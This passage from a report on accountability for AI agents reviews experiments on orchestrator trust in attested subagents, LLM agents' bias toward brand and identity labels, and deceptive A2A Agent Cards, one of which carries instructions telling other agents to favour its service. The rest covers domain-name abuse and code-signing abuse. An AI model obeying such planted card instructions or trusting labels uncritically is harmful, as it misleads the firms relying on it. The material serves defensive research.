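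Every run in this test used the same orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The researchers give no margins of error, and the increase under OpenClaw is only 0.2 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. The scoring scale is also odd, because a run scores 0 only if the agents actively blocked the danger, and 20 if it ended safely because they avoided it. Part of the increase could therefore come from agents avoiding the danger instead of blocking it.

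The other measures don't clearly support the explanation. The researchers scored eight kinds of failure under each of three harnesses, for 24 measures. Attestation improved 11, worsened 12 and left one unchanged. The measure closest to their explanation is how far an orchestrator grants authority based on identity instead of evidence. It rose from 4.7 to 5.7 under OpenCode and from 5.2 to 5.4 under OpenClaw. It stayed at 4.5 under Pi, although terminal harm there rose by 2.8 points.

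The comparison also changes more than one thing, because the runs without a safeguard include tasks with hidden and false identities. Attestation publishes each subagent's real provider and model, so it may have revealed hidden identities and corrected false ones as well as making true ones more believable. A cleaner test would compare true labels with and without proof.

Hiding identities improved 20 of the 24 measures. Orchestrators became noticeably more alert to security risks. But terminal harm rose slightly under two harnesses, and the average across all three barely changed, from 18.3 to 18.2. The orchestrators seem to have reasoned better without ending up in safer states.

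### What the attestation covered

The attestation in TrustFork uses a trusted list of each subagent's provider and model. Before the orchestrator chooses, software compares each subagent's settings with the list. If anything differs, it rejects the whole line-up. Otherwise, it publishes an attestation for each subagent and later blocks any request that would run on a different model. The list doesn't include the subagents' goals, and the risky subagent passes because it runs on the model it names, much as the payment agent passed every check.

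The labels in TrustFork only partly resemble an identity system, because a model name doesn't identify a person or company that a victim could sue. Nobody could sanction the risky subagent or revoke its identity, and one subagent in four was always risky, however good the labels were. TrustFork therefore tests whether labels mislead a relying party, but not the two benefits that supporters expect, fewer thieves and faster intervention. The orchestrator also had to consult at least one of the four subagents, whereas a firm can refuse to deal with any agent it doesn't know.

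Family labels may also have their own effect. In mixed line-ups, orchestrators gave the subagent from their own family about 20 percentage points more of the work than an even split would. Orchestrators have no such tie to a company like Brightledger, though they may still respond differently to different company names.

### Well-known names

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests. They compared results that met the same requirements and rotated the order so that each appeared in every position. Every model favored some websites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

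The agents' preference for certain sites could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent picked exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model picked the worse item 68 percent of the time. This fell to 2 percent when the sites were swapped, and was 19 percent when both items came from neutral sites.

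Items from a preferred site might be better in ways that the listed requirements missed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the name. In a second experiment, the researchers isolated it by keeping each item's title and text and swapping only the displayed sources. In all three areas, all 12 models chose the same item more often when it appeared under the preferred source, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

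Agents can learn to favor a name from a pattern in their training. Song and colleagues invented pairs of website names and trained three models to choose the better of two products. When one name accompanied the better product in 80 percent of the training examples, the models later chose that name 70 to 75 percent of the time between equally good products. When the names were unrelated to quality in training, the models chose each about half the time. Models could plausibly learn to favor a "verified" label in the same way. If its early holders are mostly reputable, models may keep favoring the label after thieves start to get it, as some people may have done with privacy seals.

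Names also matter more when other information is missing. If a shopper set a price limit and a product's listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that their preferred shop was usually cheap. When both listings showed the same acceptable price, all five models tested were less likely to choose the preferred shop, by 3 to 28 percentage points. A relying agent doesn't know how an unknown payment agent has treated earlier customers, and it could easily fill that gap with its associations with the owner's name. A record of conduct might therefore protect the firm better than a disclaimer would.

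Disclaimers did little in these experiments. Song and colleagues told agents that a website had no relation to a product's price, and their choices hardly changed. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for news. The researchers gave models three articles on each of 3,855 events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favor any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. If agents treat identity labels the same way, an instruction such as "verified does not mean safe" may not achieve much.

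Specific instructions worked better. When Khan and colleagues told a model to put price first in choosing among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest seller 70 percent of the time, up from 48.4 percent. A firm might do better to tell its agent what to look for in a payment agent than what to ignore.

The same models interpreted credentials unreliably, giving different weight to "established in" a certain year than to the equivalent number of years. An agent's reaction to the long history of a DNSid identity could therefore depend on how someone words it, a problem that a fixed rule in ordinary software would not have.

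Models also had trouble recognizing the same source under different names. One preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its usual name but only 53 percent of the time under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit such confusion by using names that resemble a trusted brand. Unearned trust may therefore go mainly to famous names and their imitators. If so, a verified label might help a thief with an unknown company less than critics fear, and it might help an honest newcomer less too.

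Some of these preferences are sensible if the models know nothing else about a source. In the same study, the models mostly chose medical journals for medical papers and an electronics shop for electronics.

### Taking the names away

Even a label without a name can change an agent's mind. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied groups of five AI agents that answered questions, saw another agent's answer and then revised their own. The only labels told each agent which answer was its own and which came from a peer. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the agent switched to its peer's answer and how often it kept its own. They model the gap between these rates as a sum:

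gap = difference in belief + identity bias

The first term is how much more plausible the agent already found the peer's answer than its own. The second is the extra weight it gives an answer because of the label. An agent can't add that weight when the labels are hidden, so subtracting the gap without labels from the gap with labels estimates the bias.

On medical questions with identity labels, the model Qwen-32B switched to its peer's answer 80.0 percent of the time and kept its own 19.2 percent of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 percent, a gap of 0.024. The difference between the two gaps, 0.584, is the estimated identity bias, but the version without labels also shuffled the order of the answers, which may account for some of it. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, the bias was toward the peer's answer.

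Removing the labels left the groups' accuracy largely unchanged, so a large bias in how agents treat each other doesn't necessarily lead to worse results. The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Orchestrators in TrustFork favored their own family, while agents in these debates favored others over themselves. On the medical questions, agents followed a peer in the role of a doctor less often than one in the role of a general assistant, perhaps because the two were about equally accurate. Predicting whether agents will defer to a label such as "verified owner" therefore requires testing that label on the models in use.

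A firm can check identities without showing the results to the agent that chooses between candidates, just as an identity layer can keep records for investigators without showing shoppers a mark. Ordinary software could verify each candidate, record its owner and reject any that break a fixed rule. The firm's agent would then compare the rest, identified only as A, B, C and D, on price, terms and past performance. But the agent would lose some useful information, such as the fact that candidate C belongs to the firm's own bank. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be a helpful clue when it reflects real differences in expertise.

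### Signed descriptions that deceive

Hiding a candidate agent's name doesn't help if the rest of its description is misleading. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google released in 2025, an agent's provider publishes an *Agent Card*, a file that describes the agent and its skills. An orchestrator reads the card before deciding whether to use the agent, usually with no human watching. The provider can also sign the card.

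Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that a validly signed card may still be deceptive, because the signature doesn't show that the description is true. They identify ten kinds of manipulation. For example, a provider may exaggerate its agent's skills or insert text that reads like an instruction to the orchestrator. The signature proves who published the deceptive card, which is useful to an investigator but doesn't protect an orchestrator that has already relied on it.

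Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid A2A cards. Two reviewers judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained instructions for other agents to recommend its own service first for certain requests about cryptocurrency. Deceptive cards were a small minority, but 310 cards are weak evidence of what would happen if A2A became widespread.

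The researchers also tested whether AI models could screen cards before an orchestrator acted on them. The best of nine models caught 97.0 percent of the manipulations the team had planted in real cards, and wrongly flagged one of 60 untouched cards. The worst caught 33.7 percent. On the 310 cards from the web, the best model flagged 25 of the 28 the reviewers distrusted, along with 14 harmless ones. A separate check on content is therefore feasible, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model.

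The study measured how well models detect bad cards, not how often such cards mislead a working orchestrator. The screening also covers only a card's text. The payment agent's card could have described its service accurately and passed, with or without a signature.

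## Observation of domain names: abuse, registrant records and registrar duties

Registrars have sold domain names to nearly anyone for decades, and criminals have bought millions of them. DNSid and the Agent Name Service depend on the same registrars and ownership records. Registries and regulators have tried to reduce this abuse by checking buyers' identities, raising prices, or making registrars act on complaints. The results are better evidence about identity checks than any yet available for AI agents.

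### From complaint to suspension

ICANN has contracts with the registries and registrars of general domain endings such as .com, but not with their customers, so it can act against an abusive name only by pressing one of these companies to act. A registrar that breaks the rules may lose the accreditation it needs to sell these names. ICANN's abuse terms don't cover country endings such as Denmark's .dk.

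A registrar must collect accurate contact details from each registrant. It then has 15 days to check them, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a 2026 briefing for the committee that represents governments at ICANN. The registrar typically emails the details to the registrant and asks for confirmation. A confirmation shows that the email address works but not whose it is. Anyone can look up the registrant record through the WHOIS service or its successor, RDAP, though the public version now rarely includes a name.

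Suppose a fake bank site appears under a newly registered name. The bank can complain to the registrar, and security companies can add the name to *blocklists*, which email services and browsers use to protect their users. The registrar or the registry can also suspend the name. But if a criminal has broken into an honest shop's website and put the fake pages there, suspending the shop's name harms the shop and its customers. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by ICANN, explains that the company hosting the site has to remove the fake pages in such cases. A hijacked AI agent would pose the same problem.

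### How many names criminals buy

People registered 85 million domain names under generic top-level domains in 2025. By 18 May 2026, 8.5 million of these, or 10 percent, were on blocklists, according to *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026). Rose and Aaron, who work for Interisle, a consulting firm that studies domain abuse, estimate that criminals registered about 98 percent of the blocklisted names themselves. The rest belonged to honest owners whose sites criminals had hacked.

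Rose and Aaron think the true share could be 20 percent. Some criminals leave a name unused for months because blocklist operators are more suspicious of new names, so more of the 2025 names will be added to blocklists later. Blocklists also miss many names. ICANN researchers looked at names apparently registered in batches, and for every three on a blocklist they found about two more in the same batches that were on no list. Rose and Aaron apply this ratio to the 10.1 million names they expect on blocklists by the end of 2026, which gives 16.8 million. The calculation assumes that the other names in a blocklisted name's batch belong to the same criminal, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

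The lower figure has critics too. A contributor to ICANN's policy mailing list (2026) compared blocklist entries to hearsay, because they are other people's accusations, not direct evidence of what someone did with a name. Still, blocklists probably miss more than they wrongly include. In May 2025 the FBI published more than 332,000 names connected to FUNNULL, a company that supplied infrastructure for online investment scams. Only 56.6 percent of them appeared on the blocklists that Rose and Aaron monitored.

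Five registrars sold half of the blocklisted names. The shares vary enormously between registrars:

| Registrar | New names in 2025 | Blocklisted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | 12,369,981 | 586,799 | 4.7% |
| Namecheap | 10,204,514 | 816,805 | 8.0% |
| Dynadot | 4,900,809 | 1,029,018 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2,481,620 | 997,771 | 40.2% |
| NiceNIC | 180,404 | 157,970 | 87.6% |

All five need ICANN's accreditation, so accreditation alone tells a relying party very little about a registrar's customers.

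Identity Digital, where DNSid began, runs 12 of the 20 general endings with the highest blocklisted shares. It runs hundreds of endings, many of them small, so it would appear often in almost any such list. But one of the 12, .pink, shows how much abuse an open ending can attract. It grew from 5,800 names in June 2024 to almost 42,000 in March 2025, and Rose and Aaron connect 76 percent of its names in September 2025 to abusive buyers, mainly FUNNULL. The share of .pink names that owners renewed fell from its usual 60 to 70 percent to 3.1 percent by December 2025.

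Estimates of the share of phishing domains registered in bulk differ widely. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) puts it at 37 percent. A forum post, *DNS abuse from retroactive to proactive*, summarizes an academic study that found 7.9 percent among phishing domains that attackers had registered themselves. The studies evidently count different things, and ICANN's discussions stalled partly because nobody had a clear definition of bulk registration.

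### What attracts phishers

Nosyk and colleagues studied why criminals prefer some registrars and domain endings to others. They collected 14,474 domain names that phishers had registered and that appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. They then compared 1,066 pairs of a registrar and an ending, such as Hostinger and .online, to see how the number of phishing names varied with 14 features of the offer.

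| Feature | Difference in the number of phishing names |
|---|---|
| Software can open accounts or register names automatically | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Registrar accepts cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Each dollar off the ordinary price | +7% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |

In the detailed results of *INFERMAL*, the 49 percent figure applies to advertised discounts, although the abstract attributes it to each dollar off the registration fee, and Rose and Aaron repeat this. An ordinary price difference of a dollar is associated with only about 7 percent more phishing names.

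ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) stresses that these are correlations. None of the 14 features measures a registrar's size, so a large registrar that offers automatic registration might have many phishing names because it sells many names. In a second analysis, Nosyk and colleagues compared the phishing names with about 15,400 harmless ones, sampled to reflect each registrar's share of the market. A $10 discount was still associated with about 14 percent higher odds that a name was malicious, and restrictions with 19 percent lower odds. The ordinary price didn't significantly predict whether a name was malicious once the model included the other features, even though phishing names cost $4.71 on average and harmless ones $8.62.

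The two estimates seem to conflict with ICANN's conclusion that restrictions did not appear to deter honest buyers. If restricted offers have 63 percent fewer phishing names than unrestricted ones, but only 19 percent lower odds that a name is malicious, they must also have roughly half as many honest names as unrestricted offers. The two models differ too much for this to be exact, but it suggests that restrictions keep out many honest people as well as criminals. The restricted category also combines identity checks with rules that limit a domain ending to one region or profession, so the 63 percent isn't an estimate of the effect of verifying identity alone.

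Faster suspension did little to deter phishers in the first analysis. Phishing names stayed up for about an hour on average after they reached a blocklist, which is long enough to collect many passwords. But Nosyk and colleagues counted a name as malicious only if it was suspended within a month, which left out names that registrars ignored. The academic study in the forum post found that phishing names stayed accessible for an average of 11.5 days after detection. *INFERMAL* is good evidence that suspending names in one hour instead of three deters few phishers, but can't show what happens when a registrar suspends almost nothing.

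### China asks for papers

In 2007 and 2008, anyone could buy a .cn name for one yuan, or about 10 to 15 US cents, with little paperwork. Spammers bought large numbers of them and abandoned them once they were blocklisted. On 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry began to require paper documents, validate them and limit registrations by individuals. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan at about the same time, so a thousand names cost a spammer around $10,000 instead of $100 to $150.

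Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked the names that appeared in spam from November 2009 to March 2010 and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000. New spam registrations under .cn almost stopped within days. Much of the fall came just before the announcement, so the researchers suspected that some spammers knew about the rule in advance. For another six weeks, the spammers kept using .cn names they had already bought. Then, in a single week in late January, they switched to Russian .ru names, which they had hardly used before. The total volume of spam did not change.

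The rule worked very well for .cn but hardly helped people who received spam. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the effect to cost, since spammers moved to the next cheapest domain ending, but price and paperwork changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Russia planned a similar identity rule for April 2010 (Krebs on Security, 2010), but it doesn't seem to have driven spammers out quickly. According to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*, a security company found in a later August that a third of the distinct domains in its spam were still .ru.

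China's improvement may not have lasted either. ICANN wrote in 2025 that .cn and .dk both require identity verification, but .cn remains among the most abused domain endings while .dk has little abuse. It attributes the difference to the quality of the checks and to wider conditions in each country, and warns that criminals can get past a check with stolen documents.

### Denmark checks its registrants

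The Danish registry started checking registrants' identities in November 2017. Danish registrants prove who they are with the national digital ID, and the registry compares the result with the official register of people or companies. It assesses the risk of each foreign registrant and asks the riskier ones for documents.

DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*, an announcement from the registry's parent organization, gives figures from before and after. An analyst commissioned by DIFO found 3,075 probable scam shops under .dk in November 2017, or 6.73 percent of its active web shops. The same analysis found 475, or 1.03 percent, at the end of March 2018.

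An 85 percent fall in about four months is hard to explain without the identity checks, and DIFO mentions no price rise that could account for it. But DIFO had an interest in the result, the analysis has no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the missing shops reopened under .com. Danish internet providers currently block 3,578 domains under court orders, mostly over intellectual property and gambling. Only 7 end in .dk, while 1,009 end in .com. Danes can therefore still easily reach unlawful sites, though seldom under .dk.

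Denmark's registry, now called Punktum dk, also does more than check identities. It monitors names for phishing, malware and scams, and its terms let it suspend a name for obvious financial crime. According to its report *dk a secure domain*, Punktum dk, which has about 1.3 million names, contacted 953 registrants about suspected abuse in 2025 and found that the abuse usually stopped soon afterwards. When it contacted registrants whose identity it hadn't already approved, it also demanded proof of identity.

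| Ground for complaint in 2025 | Complaints | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate contact details | 48 | 9 |
| Obvious risk of economic crime | 51 | 3 |
| Imitating another name | 17 | 0 |
| Manifestly illegal acts | 4 | 0 |

The numbers are small, but Punktum dk suspended names more readily for false details than for crime. A registry can fairly easily establish that an address is wrong, while deciding that a shop is fraudulent takes judgment and may lead to a dispute. Identity rules can help enforce rules about conduct because, when the registry suspects abuse, it checks who the registrant is and can suspend the name if the registrant can't or won't prove their identity.

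The Danish checks are also becoming an identity mark. In June 2026 Punktum dk began showing in its public directory whether each registrant had passed the check. Its announcement, *We are now displaying the registrant's ID status* (2026), calls this a "digital stamp of approval" and tells businesses that a .dk address should signal credibility. The check covers only identity and contact data, but a shopper who reads the announcement could easily expect it to cover more.

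### When registrant records went private

Investigators used to read registrants' names and addresses in WHOIS. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, registrars hid the personal details of European registrants, and some hid everyone's. By November 2024, nearly 90 percent of domain names under generic endings such as .com had no identifying contact information in the public record, according to a report by Interisle. Another reason is that registrars sell or give away privacy services. Free ones were available for 96.6 percent of the phishing registrations that Nosyk and colleagues studied.

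Public records were useful even when false. Nosyk and colleagues describe earlier research on .eu, in which 20 campaigns accounted for 80 percent of malicious registrations. In three campaigns, the attackers gave combinations of street addresses and countries that did not exist. An invented address can't be used to find the registrant, but an investigator who sees the same one on 300 domain names can group them and report them together.

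Without those details, outsiders have to infer connections from other clues. Rose and Aaron did this for .loan, a domain ending that had 132,258 names in September 2025. They started from 76,892 blocklisted names, looked for others registered minutes apart, through the same registrar, on the same servers and in a similar pattern, and found nearly 32,000 more. FUNNULL made this unusually easy by buying much of the sequence from 00001.loan to 99999.loan, whereas a more careful criminal would leave fewer clues.

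Redaction clearly made investigations harder for outsiders, but its effect on the amount of crime is unknown. The law affected most registrars at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group, and criminals were already giving false details before it. Registrars still have customers' contact details, payment records and internet addresses, so they could trace a group of names much better than Interisle can, if they had a reason to.

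### A duty to act on abuse

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly to stop or disrupt "DNS abuse" when they have good evidence that a name is being used for it. The term covers phishing, malware, networks of hijacked computers, attacks that redirect people to false sites, and spam that delivers any of these. The change added no new requirement to verify customers' identities, so it is a fairly clean test of what action against abuse achieves without better identification.

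A 2010 case gives some idea of what to expect. That September, the registrar eNom agreed to work with LegitScript, which identifies illegal online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues followed 1,223 pharmacy domain names at eNom that spammers had advertised. eNom suspended 67 percent of them, and owners moved another 12 percent to other registrars, most within three days in October. The suspensions cost the spammers real money, but only 9 percent of the pharmacy names in the study were at eNom. The rest of the trade could carry on at registrars without such an agreement.

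The duty ICANN imposes covers every accredited registrar, which should leave criminals with fewer registrars to use. Early results looked good. ICANN (2024) reported that its enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 names in the first two months. SIDN, the Dutch registry, reports in *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* that the share of abuse reports leading to successful action rose from 84 to 94 percent by the end of 2024.

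However, these totals are small compared with the scale of abuse. In its first two years of enforcement, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations, which contributed to action against more than 25,000 names, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. NiceNIC, a registrar with 88 percent of its new names on blocklists, published the article as advice to its customers. The 25,000 names are equal to about 0.3 percent of the number registered in 2025 alone that reached a blocklist. This comparison understates the duty's effect, because registrars also suspend many names without prompting from ICANN, but criminals still registered 10 percent of new names in the duty's first full calendar year.

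From July 2025 to June 2026, ICANN closed 97 percent of abuse complaints as invalid, usually because they fell outside what its contracts let it address. Excluding May 2026, which had an unusually high 6,000 invalid complaints, the share was about 95 percent. ICANN sent roughly 475 complaints to registrars over the full year.

The .loan names show that a duty to respond to complaints can leave many related names online. Most were registered after April 2024, yet registrars and the registry had removed only 7.2 percent of the blocklisted names within a year of registration, and none of the additional names that Rose and Aaron connected to them. A registrar can handle the complaints it receives very well and still leave the same customer's other names online, because the contract does not expressly oblige it to look for them. An ICANN working group is now discussing a rule that would require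 registrars to look, and aims to publish a first report by February 2027. A second group is to consider limits on automated registration by new customers.

Identifying the offender didn't help much either. On 29 May 2025, the US government imposed sanctions on FUNNULL and its administrator, which prohibited American companies from dealing with it. Rose and Aaron found that FUNNULL registered thousands more .loan names afterwards, including large sets at American registrars. The registrars may not have known that they were selling to FUNNULL, but an effective identity check at the point of sale would have told them.

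ICANN has since become stricter. In January 2026 it accused the Bulgarian registrar MainReg of failing to investigate abuse, after more than half of MainReg's names appeared to be abusive (Murphy, 2026, *Half of registrar’s domains are abusive, ICANN says*). In August it terminated the accreditation of Trustname, an Estonian registrar, after four breach notices in 78 days. According to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*, the share of Trustname's domains reported for phishing rose from about 0.7 percent in January to 10 percent in August, while the registrar was supposedly fixing the problem. ICANN now plans to examine five to seven registrars or registries each quarter based on abuse data, without waiting for a complaint (*DNS Abuse Mitigation*, 2026). Half the blocklisted names are at five registrars, so even a program that small could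 matter.

### Europe requires verification

The EU is now extending identity checks to many domain endings at once. Article 28 of NIS2, its cybersecurity directive, tells member states to make registries and registrars keep accurate registration data, have procedures to verify it, and publish the data that isn't personal, such as a company's name. The article, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, doesn't specify how to verify the data. The EU's guidance on verification isn't binding, according to DNS Research Federation's *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance*.

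Germany's law took effect in December 2025 with no transition period. On 6 March 2026 the registrar IONOS published the records of all its business registrants and stopped offering WHOIS privacy, according to Webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026). The hosting company Hetzner added identity checks for new customers. IP Twins' *NIS2 for domain name managers* (2026) reports that the German registry now runs an automatic risk assessment on every .de registration and change of owner. Austria's law took effect on 1 October 2026, according to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*.

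Other countries have moved at different speeds, and the DNS Research Federation warns that customers may look for the country with the easiest rules. SIDN, the Dutch registry, predicted this soon after the EU adopted the directive, arguing in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* that customers would move to cheap and convenient countries and that buyers with dubious motives care most about a low price.

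No figures yet compare abuse before and after these laws. Denmark's experience suggests that abuse will fall under domain endings with serious checks, and China's suggests that many of the criminals will move to other endings. A rule that only tests whether an email address works is unlikely to reduce abuse the way Denmark's checks did. Publishing company names should help investigators sooner, because it restores some of the registrant information they lost in 2018, but only for registrants that truthfully describe themselves as businesses.

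### What this means for agents

DNSid traces accountability only as far as a domain's registrant, so its reliability depends on where the registrant bought the name. Nearly half the phishing domain names that Nosyk and colleagues studied were available for $2 or less. DNSid's checks would treat such a name the same as one whose registrant's details the Danish registry had verified against an official register.

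Registrars might also have no duty to help the defrauded firm. The duty ICANN imposes on them covers phishing, malware and the other listed abuses of the domain name system, and the payment agent's theft doesn't obviously fit any of these. A registrar could suspend the name under its own terms of service, and Punktum dk could do so under its rule on financial crime, but a registrar that did nothing might well be within its contract.

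Suspension could be more useful against such agents than against phishers, though. A phishing name can earn back its cost within an hour, while the payment agent needed three weeks of good behavior before its theft. If the agent depends on a single name, losing that name early would waste the effort, but nobody has a reason to complain during those three weeks.

A firm could accept only older domain names, but criminals already wait before using a name when waiting is profitable. Rose and Aaron found that 2.32 million names registered in 2024 reached blocklists only between June and December 2025. Renewal might be a better test for now, because criminals very rarely pay for a second year. They would presumably start renewing names if doing so gave them access to payment accounts.

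Some measures against abuse would also hurt honest agent owners. A company that follows DNSid's advice to register a separate domain for each agent might use software to buy a thousand similar names in an afternoon and put them all on the same servers. This is almost exactly the pattern that Rose and Aaron used to find FUNNULL's names. Limits on automated registration would also slow the company down, unless the registrar knew it well enough to make an exception. The company could avoid the problem by creating the agents' names under one domain it already owns.

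An operator of an agent identity system could copy the Danish method without writing a code of conduct. After a credible complaint, it could require new proof of the owner's identity and withdraw the agent's identity if the owner doesn't provide that proof. This wouldn't stop a thief who is willing to be identified, but it would remove those who rely on false details. To do this, DNSid would first need an outside party with the power to revoke identities.

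Displacement may be easier to prevent for agents than it was for spam. Spammers could abandon .cn because their messages worked just as well with .ru links, and their victims had no practical way to refuse every link with a given domain ending. A firm that hires a payment agent can refuse any owner whose registry or registrar hasn't verified their legal identity. If most firms did so, a thief would gain little by moving to a domain ending with looser checks. The same policy would shut out honest newcomers from countries without a good digital ID. Firms would also have to learn which registries check properly, and neither DNSid nor a basic ANS registration provides that information.

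## Observation of signed software and app stores

Certificate authorities ask for proof of a publisher's identity before issuing a certificate for signing Windows programs, which is more than most domain registrars ask of their customers. Criminals still sign malicious programs. Researchers have collected millions of these programs, and the signatures help show which offenders an identity check keeps out and what happens when an authority revokes an identity for misconduct.

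### What a signature on a program proves

A publisher who wants to sign programs buys a *code-signing certificate* and signs each program with the matching private key. As with an agent's messages, a valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the program and that nobody has changed it since, so spyware can also have a valid signature.

Windows checks for a signature when someone opens a program from the internet or one that asks for administrator rights. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) reports that Windows usually displays the publisher's name and a warning icon if the signature is valid. If the signature is missing or invalid, Windows usually describes the publisher as untrusted and displays a more threatening icon. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) reports that antivirus programs often skip scanning signed files. A signature can therefore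 protect a malicious program even if the user never reads the publisher's name, whereas the company names in browsers had no effect unless somebody looked at them.

Code signing is an identity layer with some rules about behavior. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* that industry rules forbid certificate authorities to issue certificates for signing suspect code and require them to investigate abuse and revoke the certificates involved. But an authority examines the applicant, not the programs, which publishers sign on their own computers, and it may learn of abuse only if an outsider reports it.

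Other systems for distributing software check more than this:

| System | Publisher's identity | The program before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows code signing | A certificate authority checks it | Nobody has to examine it | The authority can revoke the certificate |
| Android developer verification | Google checks it | Registration involves no review of content | Google can take down a harmful app |
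| Apple's notarization | Apple checks it | Apple scans it automatically for malware | Apple can revoke its approval |
| Reviewed app stores | The store checks it | The store reviews it under its own rules | The store can remove the app or ban the developer |

### Whom the identity check keeps out

Kotzias and colleagues analyzed about 356,000 suspicious Windows programs from 2006 to early 2015, roughly 142,000 of them signed. They separated *malware*, such as programs that take over a computer, from *potentially unwanted programs*, such as those that insert advertisements or install other software the user didn't ask for. Unwanted programs made up at least 88 percent of the signed files.

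Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 3.2 million signed files, most of them signed after 2017. Some of the signatures in both studies were worthless, because the signer had copied them from another program or made up a certificate. The share with a certificate from a real authority differs sharply between the two kinds of program:

| Share of signed files with a certificate from a recognized authority | Malware | Unwanted programs |
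|---|---|---|
| Kotzias and colleagues | 37% | 99.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 17% | 89% |

Kotzias and colleagues conclude that identity checks pose some barrier to malware but none to unwanted programs. This makes sense because the maker of an advertising program is often a registered company that can truthfully prove who it is, and it expects to stay in business even if people who dislike its product learn its name. A gang that steals bank passwords can't give its real name so easily. An identity layer for agents would probably have a similar effect. It might discourage a thief, but not a company whose payment agent steers customers toward expensive suppliers and discloses this somewhere in its terms.

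These percentages cover only programs with some kind of signature, and most malware has none. Kim and colleagues found 325 signed programs among more than 150,000 malware samples from 2014, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. Only 189 of the 325 had valid signatures, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. The identity check may have stopped other malware writers from getting signatures, or they may not have needed them. These counts are consistent with either explanation.

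A company that wants many identities can get them lawfully. Kotzias and colleagues traced 97 certificates to OutBrowse, a distributor of unwanted programs, which had obtained them from five authorities through 40 companies in six countries. A one-year certificate cost between $60 and $499 at the time, so all 97 would have cost at most about $48,000, plus the cost of setting up the companies. Even if every certificate named a real company, a customer who looked up the name would not have learned that the other 39 belonged to the same business.

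### The trade in certificates

Criminals who can't or won't give their own names can buy certificates from people who specialize in getting them. Recorded Future, a security company, dates the first such offers on underground forums to 2015. Buyers could get certificates that a legitimate authority had issued, so Windows accepted them. *Issued for Abuse* (2018), by Kozák and colleagues, identified four leading sellers and found that by 2017 malware authors mainly bought certificates, and less often stole keys or deceived an authority themselves.

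The trade in signing certificates supports both sides of the argument. Criminals pay others to get past the identity check, so the check evidently costs them something. But they would have no reason to pay if Windows and antivirus programs treated signed and unsigned malware alike. Kozák and colleagues attribute part of the growing demand to SmartScreen, a Windows feature that warns users about unfamiliar programs. Criminals were buying certificates to avoid those warnings.

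Zhao and colleagues distinguish three ways a criminal can get a working certificate: stealing an honest publisher's private key, or applying to an authority in the name of either a real company or one that doesn't exist. They could assign only a small fraction of the certificates to any of these, because they relied on the reasons authorities gave for revoking them, and authorities seldom gave one. They also treated a company as invented if it was missing from a large public database, which lacked about a tenth of the companies in a small test.

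In the first two cases, the certificate names an innocent company, so an investigator who relied on the name alone would accuse a victim. Chan and colleagues feared that forged agent IDs would lead to the same mistake.

The abused certificates came from 46 authorities and belonged to holders in 114 countries. Some offenders chose authorities in countries with lax identity checks, much as spammers looked for lenient domain endings. Price seems to have mattered less than it did for domain names. Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between what an authority charged and how many of its certificates criminals abused, but they compared only ten authorities, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

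### What revocation did

Revoking a code-signing certificate is more complicated than revoking one for a website. A website's owner can replace an expired certificate in minutes, but copies of a signed program may be on thousands of computers when its certificate expires. Publishers can therefore have an outside service add a *timestamp*, which proves when they signed the program. By default, the signature then stays valid indefinitely if the publisher signed the program before the certificate expired and before any revocation took effect.

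Suppose a criminal signs and timestamps a malicious program on 3 March and the certificate authority finds out on 10 June. If the authority revokes the certificate as of 10 June, the program will still pass the signature check, so the authority has to backdate the revocation to 3 March or earlier. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 study by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found that authorities got such dates wrong, so signed malware stayed valid after they had revoked the certificate. News of some revocations also failed to reach users' computers.

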